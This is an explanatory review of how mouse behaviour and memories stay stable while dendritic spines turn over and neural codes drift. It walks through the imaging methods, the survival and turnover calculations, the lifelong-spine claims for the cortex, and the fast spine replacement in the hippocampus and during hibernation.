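# Stable Behavior Despite Synaptic Turnover and Representational Drift in the Brain

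## Synapses, neural codes and how their change is measured

Representational drift is a gradual change in the brain activity associated with a familiar place, smell or task, over days or weeks in which the animal's behavior stays the same. Neuroscientists first reported it about two decades ago. The brain's anatomy also changes. In adult animals, connections between neurons disappear and new ones form, sometimes within days. Yet an animal may keep a skill or a memory for months or years. How it does so is an open question, so it is also unclear whether a lasting disposition, such as a preference or an aversion, needs some physical part that lasts as long as the disposition does.

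### Neurons, synapses and memory

A neuron receives most of its signals through branching fibers called dendrites and sends its own along an output fiber called the axon. When its combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, junctions where the neuron typically releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses that make firing more likely are called excitatory. In mammals, more than 90 percent of synapses of the main excitatory type are on dendritic spines, according to the review *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain*.

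A spine is a tiny protrusion from a dendrite. On the main neurons of the cortex, a spine is typically about 1.5 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) long, with a head 0.6 micrometers wide, according to electron-microscope figures in *Current Best Practices for Analysis of Dendritic Spine Morphology and Number* (Li, Sumera and colleagues, 2023). Larger spines tend to carry stronger synapses, so researchers often use spine size to estimate synaptic strength.

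Most neuroscientists think that what an animal has learned is stored in the pattern of its synapses, meaning which neurons connect and how strongly. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (Langille and Brown, 2018) traces this idea to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them strengthens, and that such learning binds neurons into "cell assemblies". The idea is appealing because synaptic strengths determine how activity spreads from a sight or a smell to a movement. Changing them therefore changes what the animal does, and if the changes last, the new response should last too. Each strength is what researchers on artificial networks call a parameter, an adjustable quantity that sets how the network responds. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory, wherever it lies, an engram.

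The review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* reports half-lives of only two to five days for most synaptic proteins, but also notes that no single molecule need last as long as the memory. A synapse could replace its molecules a few at a time and keep its strength. The loss of whole spines is a harder objection to the idea that synapses store memories, because the synapse itself disappears. Trettenbrein (2016) argued in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* that if synapses turn over quickly even when the animal is learning nothing, the connections that supposedly hold a new memory will soon vanish. Langille and Brown replied that forming a memory still depends on modified synapses, as the first step in a longer chain of cellular events. The dispute depends partly on how many spines last and for how long.

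### Following one spine

Early studies of spines mostly used dead, chemically fixed tissue, which gives one snapshot per animal. In 2002 two laboratories used two-photon microscopy to find the same spines in living brains repeatedly over weeks. In this method, a few of the animal's neurons contain a fluorescent protein, and an infrared laser scans them through a window in the skull. The protein glows only where two photons strike a molecule at almost the same time, which happens almost exclusively at the laser's focus, so the image stays sharp some way below the surface. Researchers use blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks to find the same stretch of dendrite at the next session, then compare the images spine by spine.

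Two quantities summarize the comparison. *A subpopulation of cortical VIP-expressing interneurons with highly dynamic spines* gives them explicitly:

- Turnover ratio = (spines gained + spines lost) ÷ (spines at the earlier session + spines at the later session)
- Survival fraction = (spines at the first session − those of them since lost) ÷ spines at the first session

If a dendrite with 100 spines loses 10 and gains 10 in four days, its turnover ratio is 20 ÷ 200, or 10 percent, and its survival fraction is 90 percent. Some laboratories divide gains plus losses by the number of spines present at one session, as in *Anesthetics fragment hippocampal network activity, alter spine dynamics, and affect memory consolidation*, so the same dendrite would have a turnover ratio of 20 percent. The survival fraction is more informative about memory than the turnover ratio, provided it is measured for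 long enough. A steady turnover of 10 percent could come from a minority of short-lived spines that grow and vanish beside a permanent majority, in which case the survival curve levels off, or from the slow replacement of every spine, in which case the curve falls toward zero.

The imaging procedure can disturb what it measures. To make a window, a surgeon either thins the bone to less than 30 micrometers or removes a piece and covers the hole with glass. Thinned bone is hard to image through more than about four times, which limits long studies. Open-skull windows allow many sessions but have given much higher turnover than thinned bone, which some researchers attribute to inflammation, as *In Vivo Two-Photon Imaging of Astrocytes in GFAP-GFP Transgenic Mice* recounts. Rais and Wiegert (2026) point out in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* that repeated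 anesthesia, used in many studies of the hippocampus, also affects how long spines last.

Optical blur also causes counting errors. With a green fluorescent protein, an ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything much smaller than 0.25 micrometers, which is about the thickness of a spine's neck. Two neighboring spines can merge into one blob, and if one disappears, the blob remains and the spines appear more stable than they are. A faint spine near the threshold for counting can cause the opposite error by seeming to disappear and return. The anesthesia study counted any protrusion of at least 0.2 micrometers as a spine, and counted a spine as new if its neck had moved by 0.5 micrometers. Other teams count only spines that point sideways, because resolution is even worse in depth.

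Even a perfect count of spines does not measure how much memory is lost or kept. Most short-lived spines never form a working synapse, so losing them has little effect on the circuit. A spine that lasts for months may carry a synapse whose strength has changed considerably, so the spine's persistence is only limited evidence that the synapse's strength has stayed the same.

### Following one neuron

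To see whether a neuron's activity changes over days, researchers record it in many sessions. Much of the difficulty is in identifying the same neuron in each recording.

Calcium imaging uses a sensor protein that brightens when calcium flows into a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires. A microscope can film hundreds or thousands of neurons while a mouse runs or sniffs. Software then aligns the images from different sessions and uses each cell's position and outline to estimate the probability that two outlines belong to the same neuron. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* distinguishes two errors. A false positive treats two neurons as one, which then appears to have changed its responses. A false negative treats one neuron as two, so one cell seems to fall silent while another starts firing. Either error can be mistaken for drift.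 Many cells also can't be matched between sessions. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, the software could track only about half of the cells between any two sessions. Marking every neuron, active or not, with a second color helps to distinguish a silent cell from a missing one.

Calcium signals are also slow, and deep regions are hard to reach with light. Implanted probes avoid both problems by detecting spikes electrically. A Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon shank with recording sites about 20 micrometers apart, picks up each spike at many sites, and software sorts the spikes into putative neurons by their waveforms. But the brain shifts against the probe from day to day, so a neuron's waveform moves to other sites, some neurons pass out of range and new ones come into range. When the first reports of drift came out, many scientists suspected that such shifts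 explained them, according to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*.

Newer software estimates the probe's movement and corrects for it. For one neuron in *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the correction raised the correlation between waveforms on different days from 0.89 to 0.97. In *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes*, van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues (2024) checked for false matches by applying their method to recordings from probes that were reinserted every day and so had almost no chance of recording the same neuron twice. The method matched about 2 percent of units between consecutive days, compared with 42 percent for probes left in place. However, there is no ground truth for scoring such methods.

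A neuron's responses are often distinctive, but using them to help identify it across recordings would bias the result toward stability, because neurons whose responses had changed would fail to match and drop out of the data. Van Beest and colleagues therefore match by waveform alone, and Huang and colleagues leave task responses out of their final step.

Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, think errors of these kinds are unlikely to explain drift. Optical and electrical recordings show similar rates of drift although they harm tissue differently, the rate often holds steady for weeks, and it can differ between contexts in a single animal. Tissue damage and misidentified neurons would not readily produce these patterns. They are less confident about ruling out unmeasured changes in behavior. For example, a neuron that seems to have changed its preferred place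 may have been responding to running speed all along, and the mouse now runs differently. At a meeting of about 100 neuroscientists in April 2023, five voted at the start that drift was mostly a measurement artifact or the product of poor analysis, and by the end nobody did, The Transmitter reported.

### Codes, angles and readouts

A neuron's tuning is the way its firing varies with something in the world or in the animal's behavior, such as the animal's position in a box or the odor it is smelling. A neural code, or representation, is the pattern of activity across a group of neurons that goes with a given place, odor or movement. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) defines a representation by its correlation with stimuli, actions and cognitive variables. This is a modest standard, because a pattern can correlate with an odor even if no other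 part of the brain uses the pattern.

The list of response strengths of all the recorded neurons to one stimulus is the population vector. Suppose four neurons respond to an odor with strengths (10, 0, 4, 2) on day 1 and (2, 8, 3, 1) on day 30. If each list is an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron, the angle θ between the arrows measures how far the pattern has turned:

cos θ = (10×2 + 0×8 + 4×3 + 2×1) ÷ (√120 × √78) = 34 ÷ 96.7 ≈ 0.35

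This gives an angle of about 69 degrees. An angle of zero would mean the pattern was the same on both days, even if every response had doubled. Since firing rates cannot be negative, the angle would reach 90 degrees only if no neuron active on day 1 was active on day 30. The angle also has to be compared with a baseline, because 69 degrees would be little evidence of change over the month if two recordings from the same afternoon were already 60 degrees apart.

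Whether the change matters depends on what uses the activity. A readout is a rule that turns a population's activity into an estimate or an action, and it may be a researcher's decoding program or a downstream brain area. For example, a readout that adds the responses of the first two neurons and ignores the others gives 10 + 0 = 10 on day 1 and 2 + 8 = 10 on day 30, so its output is the same. The output of a readout that used only the first neuron would fall from 10 to 2. A change in activity that does not alter a readout's output lies in a null direction of that readout.

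Rule and colleagues argue that when a population has far more neurons than a task has variables, even random change falls mostly in null directions. Driscoll and colleagues see a difficulty with this argument because the same neurons probably code for many things at once, so a change that is harmless to the coding of one may disrupt the coding of others.

A code can also keep its geometry, the pattern of similarities among the population vectors for different stimuli. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, compare this to a circle of points drawn on a chess pawn. As the pawn turns, every point's coordinates change, but the distances between points stay the same. If each neuron passed its role to another, every population vector would change, yet any two odors would remain as similar as before. A downstream area whose synapses had not changed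 could still misread the odors, because each input would now come from a neuron with a different role. Preserved geometry therefore means that the information is still in the population, but the readout may have to change to use that information.

### What counts as drift

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as change in a task's representation that accumulates, does not return to its starting point and leaves performance on the task unchanged.

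Unlike drift, noise does not accumulate over time. The same odor never evokes exactly the same response twice, because synapses release their chemicals unreliably and attention varies, but noise alone scatters the responses around a stable average. Researchers usually test for drift by correlating each session's population vectors with those of a reference session. If there is only noise, sessions a month apart are as similar as sessions a day apart, whereas drift makes the similarity fall as the interval grows.

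Learning and forgetting change performance, which distinguishes them from drift. The distinction is not always clear, because a mouse that scores equally well every day may still be changing how it does the task, and inputs and movements are rarely identical on two days. If learning a new task changes the neural code for an old one but not performance on it, van der Veldt and colleagues count the change as drift.

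The code may also switch abruptly when the surroundings change. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Moving a mouse to a different chamber can change which of these neurons fire where within a single visit, which neuroscientists call remapping. Drift, by contrast, is slow and happens even when the chamber stays the same.

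Driscoll and colleagues object to the word "representation" in "representational drift" because it suggests an inner map of the world, when much brain activity may simply be a step on the way to an action. "Drift" is also imperfect because it has a narrower meaning in physics. The term is best taken as the name of an observation that doesn't imply a cause.

### Three claims that seem not to fit together

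The puzzle comes from holding three claims at once:

1. The pattern of connections between neurons stores learned behavior.
2. That pattern keeps changing.
3. The learned behavior does not change.

Stable behavior and synaptic turnover conflict only if changing the connections must change what they store. One reason to doubt this is that synaptic strengths, like neural activity, have null directions, so many different sets of strengths can produce the same response. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, compares drift to a nation's foreign policy, which can stay stable for decades while the people who shape it enter and leave office. Redundancy alone probably cannot keep behavior stable, though. Rule and colleagues expect changes to accumulate until they disrupt behavior, unless some process corrects them.

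One of the claims may also be false or only partly true. Trettenbrein rejects the idea that synapses store memories. The connections that matter might be a minority that last while many others come and go. Behavior might change too slightly for the usual tests to detect. A drifting code also does not prove that the connections have changed. In the model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, codes drift because neurons become more or less excitable, while every synapse stays the same.

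Each case below tests one or more of the three claims. Spine imaging helps show how much of the pattern changes, and recordings during familiar tasks help test whether behavior stays stable while neural codes change. In artificial networks, researchers can read every parameter and see which changes don't affect the output.

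## Spines in the mouse cortex that last for life

Memories could survive synaptic turnover if the synapses that store them last. In 2009, Yang, Pan and Gan argued in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories* that the mouse cortex works roughly this way. On their account, most of an adult mouse's cortical spines last until it dies, and these spines, together with a very small number that later learning adds, store its lifelong memories. They observed part of this under the microscope and calculated the rest.

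### What training does to spines

Yang and colleagues used mice in which some large excitatory neurons of the cortex's fifth layer make a yellow fluorescent protein, and imaged the upper dendrites of these cells through thinned skull. To teach a skill, they used a rotarod, a motorized rod 3 centimeters thick that sped up from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute over three minutes. Each mouse had 20 trials a day, and its score was the average speed it reached before it fell. To stay on, a mouse has to change its gait as well as run fast.

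In two days of training, one-month-old and adult mice both grew extra spines equal to about 5 to 7 percent of those already present in the forelimb area of the motor cortex. Mice that ran similar distances on a slow, steady rod showed no increase. Trained mice also showed no increase in the barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers. Two more days of the same training had no further effect, but making the mice run backwards did. The growth therefore seems to have been a response to learning something new rather than to exercise.

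The second design used experience instead of training. The researchers hung strings of beads in the cage and moved them daily, so that mice had to find a way through them to reach food and water. Spine formation in the barrel cortex rose by about 5 percent within one to two days, unless the researchers had trimmed the whiskers.

More than 75 percent of the new spines disappeared within the next two weeks, though mice that continued training kept more of them. Across mice, the share of spines that formed in the first two days and were still there on day 7 correlated strongly with that day's rotarod score (r = 0.93). The total number of new spines gained by day 7 had almost no relation to the score (r = −0.13).

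The loss of old spines over the same week correlated with the score (r = 0.94) as strongly as the survival of new spines did, so pruning may matter as much as growth. A correlation across animals also can't show whether the surviving new spines made a mouse run better or whether running better preserved the spines, so these data don't establish that those spines store the skill.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the skill would outlast a large loss of spines. They trained one-month-old mice for a week and put them back on the rod at four months, when about 30 percent of the spines present at one month had disappeared. These mice still outperformed untrained mice of the same age. Repeating the old training did not significantly increase spine formation, but running backwards did.

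The authors took this as support for a memory stored in a mostly stable circuit that can tolerate some losses. The result could also mean that the brain keeps readjusting the remaining connections so that the skill survives. The 30 percent is an average for the area, and nobody knew which spines the skill depended on, so it may not have depended on any of those that disappeared.

### How 18 months of data became a lifetime

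Yang and colleagues assumed that a mouse lives about 36 months, but their longest interval between images was 18.5 months. They did not follow any spine for a whole lifetime, and they used a fitted curve to infer that spines can last for life.

The measured part is as follows. In mice four months old, about 86 percent of spines were still present five months later if the animals lived in standard cages, and about 83 percent if they lived among the beads. The researchers combined these figures with survival over longer intervals and fitted a sum of exponential curves. An exponential curve describes a group of spines that each have the same chance of disappearing in any month, however long they have already lasted:

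Share remaining after t months = exp(−t/τ)

Here τ is the mean lifetime. The fit put about 90 percent of adult spines in a slow group, with a mean lifetime of about 90 months in standard cages and 71 months in enriched ones. Since no mouse lives that long, the number is best read as a low monthly risk of loss, about 1.1 percent for τ = 90. From four months of age to 36 months is 32 months, so the share of the slow group that survives to the end of life is:

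- Standard cages: exp(−32/90) ≈ 0.70
- Enriched cages: exp(−32/71) ≈ 0.64

The slow group is 90 percent of the total, so this comes to about 63 and 57 percent of all the spines a mouse has at four months. Fewer of the spines present at one month last that long, because young mice prune heavily. In standard cages, about 78 percent of those spines survive the second month of life. The calculation 0.78 × 0.90 × exp(−34/90) then gives 0.48, which matches the 48 percent that Yang and colleagues report. They report 37 percent for enriched cages.

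The curve looks sound over the period with data. It predicts that 0.90 × exp(−18/90), or about 74 percent, of adult spines remain after 18 months. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) cites a figure of 73.9 percent for the barrel cortex over that interval, from Zuo and colleagues (2005). Gan was also an author of the 2005 study, so this is not an independent check.

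The extrapolation covers roughly the last 13 months of life and is valid only if old mice lose spines no faster than younger adults do. Yang and colleagues imaged most of the 57 mice only twice, so their long-term curves for old and new spines combine single intervals from different animals. They treated spines as different only if they lay more than 0.7 micrometers from the expected position. If a spine vanished between two images taken months apart and another grew in nearly the same spot, the two would count as one survivor. The true survival could therefore be somewhat lower than 86 percent.

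There is much less direct evidence for spines that form in adulthood. Of 42 spines that appeared during two days of rotarod training, 2 remained three months later. In the barrel cortex, 2 of 50 new spines remained after five months. With counts this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 16 percent. From the rate at which new spines accumulate, the researchers estimated that about 0.8 percent of each day's new spines join a group with a mean lifetime of 73 to 80 months. Spines left from a two-day experience would then make up about 0.04 percent of the total by the end of life. The researchers calculate that this is still about two million spines, enough to affect behavior. That may be right, but the estimate depends heavily on the far end of a fitted curve, and only four new spines were observed to last at least three months.

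### Other evidence that lasting spines matter

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009) reported much better survival of new spines in *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*. They taught one-month-old mice to reach for a single seed with one forelimb. Within an hour of the first session, 10.6 percent of the spines on the imaged dendrites were new since the day before, compared with 4.7 percent in untrained mice. Mice that reached for a seed placed too far away to grasp showed no increase. Of the spines that formed in the first four days, 42.3 percent remained on day 120 in mice that had trained for 16 days, compared with 13.5 percent in controls.

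Longer training probably explains part of the gap between 42 percent and the 4 to 5 percent that Yang and colleagues saw, since they too found that continued practice preserves new spines. It can't explain why even untrained mice kept 13.5 percent, but with a count as small as 2 of 42, that difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues therefore provide the better evidence that learning can add spines that last for months. The two studies used similar methods, though, with the same line of mice and imaging through the skull, and four months is only a small part of a mouse's life.

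Mice also kept the seed-reaching skill after four months without practice, reaching well on the first day back. Retraining led to no more spine turnover than occurred in untrained adults. When the researchers gave trained mice a different task, handling strands of capellini pasta, new spines formed at a high rate, yet about 96 percent of the surviving spines from the reaching task stayed in place. Xu and colleagues concluded that different skills use different sets of synapses, which would explain how a mouse can learn new skills without losing old ones.

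Estimates of how many spines are long-lived vary widely. In *Transient and persistent dendritic spines in the neocortex in vivo*, Holtmaat, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2005) called a spine persistent if it lasted at least eight days. They found that 35 percent of spines were persistent at two to three weeks of age, 54 percent in adolescence and early adulthood, and 73 percent at six to seven months. It is hard to reconcile 86 percent of spines lasting five months with about a quarter of spines in a mature mouse not lasting eight days. In the auditory cortex, fewer than half of the spines on one set of neurons remained after 20 days, and turnover in the hippocampus is faster than in most of the cortex. Neuroscientists attribute such differences to the brain region, the animal's age and the imaging method. The claim that most spines last for life is therefore safest for the neurons and regions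 that Yang and colleagues imaged.

Holtmaat and colleagues also found that most thick spines lasted for months, while some thin ones appeared and disappeared within days. Thick spines tend to carry stronger synapses, so the long-lived spines probably account for a larger share of a circuit's total synaptic strength than of its spines.

All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether a skill depends on particular spines, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) used a modified protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light. After mice had learned the rotarod, the researchers shone light on the motor cortex, and the mice lost the new skill. According to the review *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, the mice did no worse on a different task they had learned earlier, so the light had not damaged movement in general.

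*Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, a later paper from the same group, helps to explain why. More than half of the spines that strengthened when mice learned to cross a beam had not strengthened during rotarod training, whereas retraining on one task strengthened the same spines again. The University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain* reports that the spines involved in the memory were dense on only 10 to 20 percent of the cortex's neurons.

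This is the strongest evidence here that spines play a causal role in memory, but the memory was only hours or a day old. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the light impaired the skill if it came just after training or a day later, but not two days later. By then, the probe may no longer have marked the right spines, or the skill may no longer have depended on them. To support the claim that persistent spines underlie lifelong memory, researchers would need to remove the surviving spines months after training and find that the skill was lost.

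### A spine can last without staying the same

Even if Yang and colleagues are right about how long spines last, those spines can still change in strength. Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein (2017), in *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections*, see the volatility of connections as a fundamental challenge to the theory that synapses store memories.

Raman and O'Leary note that the heads of the barrel-cortex spines that lasted 18 months changed in diameter by more than 25 percent on average. Volume scales with the cube of diameter, so a head that widens by 25 percent nearly doubles in volume (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), and one that narrows by 25 percent loses more than half (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). In the auditory cortex, more than 70 percent of spines changed size by over half within 20 days. If volume is a fair guide to strength, the strength of a lasting spine's synapse is far from constant.

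Some of this change may be measurement error. A quarter of a typical head's width is only 0.15 micrometers, too little for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. *Environmental enrichment enhances patterning and remodeling of synaptic nanoarchitecture* notes that most earlier studies in living animals therefore estimated spine size from brightness. Ziv and Brenner (2018) report in *Synaptic Tenacity or Lack Thereof* that direct measurements of connection strength fluctuate to a similar degree, so error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

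Synapses change size even when neurons are silent, so the changes do not simply record what the animal is learning. If they did, they would be no threat to the theory. Minerbi and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity*, blocked all spiking in cultured neurons with a toxin, and the rate of size change fell by about half. Raman and O'Leary put the share that persisted in this experiment higher, at about 75 percent. Something similar seems to happen in living animals. Raman and O'Leary cite Nagaoka and colleagues (2016), who studied the visual cortex of mice in enriched surroundings and found a spine turnover of 15 percent over two days, compared with 7 to 8 percent when a drug suppressed spiking.

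Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, used a different method to estimate how much of the change in synapse size comes from activity history. When one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, both have the same history of activity. If that history controlled their size, they should grow and shrink together, but they do so only weakly. Ziv and Brenner, who reviewed this work along with electron-microscope studies of brain tissue, give correlations of about 0.25 to 0.35 and conclude that activity history explains at most 40 percent of the change. Even large spines, which many neuroscientists regard as the product of strengthening, form in normal proportions in mouse brains with almost no excitatory transmission.

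At least half of the change in synapse size appears to have little to do with learning. In cultured neurons, the pattern of large and small synapses noticeably breaks down within days. If the same happened in the cortex over months, a mouse could keep most of its spines and still lose whatever information was stored in their relative strengths.

The size of each synapse might fluctuate around its own set point, perhaps fixed by a relatively stable core of scaffold proteins. A large synapse would then stay large on average, and the pattern of sizes would persist despite the fluctuations. Ziv and Brenner treat this as an open possibility. The pattern eroded steadily in every experiment they reviewed, but some of it remained when the experiments ended.

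More recent measurements offer some support for set points. *Synaptic turnover is both stable and dynamic* summarizes its authors' 2023 work, in which they watched unstimulated spines for about an hour. A spine that had just grown was more likely to shrink next, and one that had just shrunk was more likely to grow. Set points would produce this pattern, but so would random error in measuring size, since an overestimate in one image makes the spine appear to grow and then shrink. The researchers also found that large spines tended to shrink and small ones to grow. If all the spines are moving toward a common average rather than toward their own set points, the differences between them will fade.

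A 2026 study of the hippocampus, *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, followed the volumes of 871 spines over 13 days. The ranking of spines by size on each neuron was moderately consistent, so their relative strengths changed, but not quickly. Thirteen days is too short to show whether this consistency would level off or keep declining. Ziv and Brenner called for very long measurements in living animals to settle this question, which remains open for cortical spines that last for months.

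Raman and O'Leary give a different reply, which does not need set points. They divide all synaptic change into fluctuations, which don't depend on the task, and compensatory plasticity, which on average reduces the errors that fluctuations cause. The compensation only has to restore good performance in the circuit as a whole, without returning each synapse to its old strength.

They then simulated a network with a constant rate of fluctuation and raised the rate of compensation in steps to find which rate gave the lowest error on a learned task. The error was lowest when compensation changed the synapses less than the fluctuations did. Their mathematical analysis shows that, for a wide range of circuits, the best rate of compensation is at most equal to the rate of fluctuation. In a circuit that maintains its memories well, half or more of the synaptic change should therefore be unrelated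 to learning, as the experiments found. Eppler and colleagues propose that the compensation comes from animals continually relearning the regularities of their surroundings, even when nothing in them is new.

Persistent spines can still matter under either proposal. A spine that stays in place keeps two particular neurons connected, which may reduce how much compensation is needed. But in Raman and O'Leary's simulation, the error stayed about the same while individual synaptic strengths kept changing, so the network kept its skill without a fixed set of strengths.

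## Hippocampal spines replaced within weeks or removed by artificial hibernation

Spines are replaced much faster in the hippocampus than in the cortical areas where most seem to last for months. A mouse needs its hippocampus to recall a new place or event for about the first three to four weeks, but often not afterwards. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, asked whether hippocampal synapses last as long as memories depend on the hippocampus. They studied CA1, a part of the hippocampus that receives much of its input from a neighboring part, CA3. A CA3 neuron usually connects to a CA1 neuron through a single synapse, so losing one spine typically disconnects the two cells.

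### Why crowded spines look stable

CA1 lies more than a millimeter below the surface of a mouse's brain. To reach it, the researchers implanted a glass tube just above it and inserted a microendoscope, a thin lens that carries the laser's focus down to the tissue. They then imaged the same dendrites every three days.

The main difficulty was that spines are far denser in CA1 than in most of the cortex, and the microendoscope could not separate two spines less than about 0.6 micrometers apart. To find out how many spines the microendoscope was missing, Attardo and colleagues imaged the same dendrites in brain slices with STED microscopy, which uses a second laser to suppress the glow around the edge of the focus. It resolved details of about 0.07 micrometers. Of the objects that looked like single spines through the microendoscope, 23 percent were two spines and 6 percent were three.

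At this density, merging can make spines look much more stable than they are. If each spine has a 37 percent chance of surviving ten days, a blob made of two spines has a 60 percent chance (1 − 0.63²) of still being there, because only one of them needs to survive. For three spines, the chance is 75 percent (1 − 0.63³). New growth near the sites of lost spines makes them look even more stable.

In the raw images, about 73 percent of spines seemed to be in the same place at two sessions separated by a long interval. Permanent spines should also have been visible at every session in between, but only 46 percent of spines appeared in all the sessions over 21 days. Many of the spines that seemed to persist must have vanished and then returned, or been replaced by a neighbor too close to tell apart.

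To correct for merging, the researchers simulated dendrites with known spine densities and lifetimes, blurred the images as the microendoscope would, and scored them by eye. The scores gave too low a density and too long a lifetime, by amounts that a mathematical model of merging predicted well. They could then take any assumption about the real spines, calculate the survival curve that the microscope would show, and compare it with the curve they had measured over 46 days. Each candidate had a share p of permanent spines, while the rest had a mean lifetime τ:

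True share surviving after t days = p + (1 − p) × exp(−t/τ)

The best fit had no permanent spines (p = 0) and a mean lifetime of about 10 days. This would leave exp(−30/10), or about 5 percent, of the original spines after 30 days. The lifetime is uncertain, and the researchers summarize it as one to two weeks, which would leave roughly 1 to 12 percent.

Some models with a permanent group of spines fitted the data less well, but not badly enough to reject. The better-supported conclusion is that CA1 has a much smaller share of permanent spines than the cortex, if any. When the researchers reanalyzed earlier images of the cortex with the same method, the best models had 50 to 60 percent permanent spines, and models with none fitted very poorly. The correction therefore does not always eliminate permanent spines from the estimate.

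A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of synaptic strengthening require, also affected the two regions differently. Blocking these receptors makes cortical spines more stable, but in CA1 it briefly raised the rate of spine loss to about twice the rate of growth, and spine density fell by 12 percent. Eight further sessions in an enriched cage produced no detectable change in CA1 turnover.

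Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, largely avoided merging by using STED microscopy in living mice. They removed a piece of the cortex above CA1 and imaged the dendrites through the opening. After four days, 60.8 percent of the original spines remained, whereas ordinary two-photon imaging gave 74.9 percent. They measured about 2.1 spines per micrometer, and estimated 2.9 after allowing for spines hidden above or below the dendrite. Attardo and colleagues had inferred 2.6 from their model, so the two methods agree fairly well.

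The survival figures also fit a short lifetime. About 78 percent of spines remained after two days. At a constant rate of loss, 61 percent (0.78²) would remain after four days, which is close to the observed survival. If every spine had the same chance of loss, the mean lifetime would be about eight days. If half the spines were permanent and the others lasted five days on average, as in the cortex, about 72 percent would have remained after four days. But the data come from only 14 dendrites in three mice, and four days is too short to rule out a small group of very durable spines.

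### Which spines last longer

Pfeiffer and colleagues found that spines present at all three of their sessions had larger heads than the others. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, a 13-day study of CA1 co-authored by Attardo, tracked spine volumes and also found that larger and older spines lasted longer. Within a 12-day window, spines already present on the first day lasted an average of 2.7 days longer than newly formed ones. The difference by size was smaller, with spines at the 75th percentile lasting about 0.7 days longer than those at the 25th. A model that treats spines as a single population with the same chance of loss is therefore an approximation.

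Rais and Wiegert tested which spines carried working connections. Every four days for 16 days, they used light to activate CA3 neurons on one side of the brain in awake mice and recorded calcium signals in CA1 spines on the other side. Of 929 spines, 175 responded in at least one session. The responsive spines were larger than the others, closer together and less likely to disappear.

Of all the spines seen at any time, 19.7 percent were present in every session. That total includes many spines that grew after the first session, so 19.7 percent is not a survival fraction. Another 17.8 percent were there at the start and later disappeared for good. Excluding spines that came and went, about half of the original ones lasted 16 days, compared with the 20 percent that a ten-day lifetime predicts. Merging could account for some of this gap, since Rais and Wiegert used two-photon imaging, and so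 could the repeated anesthesia in the earlier studies.

Most of the spines that responded did so in only one of the five sessions, but the share of responding spines on a given dendrite and the dendrite's average response stayed about the same. A CA1 neuron might therefore receive a steady amount of input from a group of CA3 neurons while the individual synapses delivering it change. Some of the apparent change is probably noise, since weak responses can fall below the detection threshold. The light activated a large group of CA3 neurons at once, so the experiment doesn't show that a dendrite's response to any particular memory was stable.

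Attardo and colleagues suggest that hippocampal synapses are short-lived because the hippocampus stores memories only temporarily, leaving the cortex to keep them for longer. This would remove much of the conflict between synaptic turnover and lasting memory. But they did not test any memories, and the lifetime of spines only loosely matches how long memories depend on the hippocampus. Spines last ten days on average, so half are gone within a week and only 12 percent remain after three weeks, when the mouse may still need its hippocampus to remember. Even a memory of a few weeks would have to outlast most of the connections that were present when it formed. Some neuroscientists also think that the hippocampus permanently stores the details of where an event took place.

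### Synapses that disappear in the cold

Hibernating animals lose synapses much faster than this. They spend much of the winter in torpor, a state of low metabolism and body temperature, interrupted by short periods of waking. In 1992 work described in the review *Extreme Neuroplasticity of Hippocampal CA1 Pyramidal Neurons in Hibernating Mammalian Species*, Popov and colleagues found that CA3 neurons of Siberian ground squirrels had shorter dendrites with fewer branches and fewer spines in torpor than in summer. According to Scientific American, the neurons had more than made up the loss within two hours of the squirrels waking, and a day later they had pruned many of the extra connections. Because the researchers compared stained tissue from different animals, they could not tell whether the old connections had returned or new ones had replaced them.

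Evidence also conflicts on what squirrels remember after hibernation. *Memory on ice* (2026) describes Columbian ground squirrels that learned a maze before nine months of hibernation. On their first attempt afterwards, they outperformed squirrels new to the maze by 41 to 98 percent, depending on the measure, and the new squirrels needed at least five trials to catch up. NeuWrite West's *Squirrel Pops & Shy Spines* recounts an older experiment in which ground squirrels did worse on learned tasks after hibernation but still recognized familiar animals. Hibernation may therefore spare some memories better than others.

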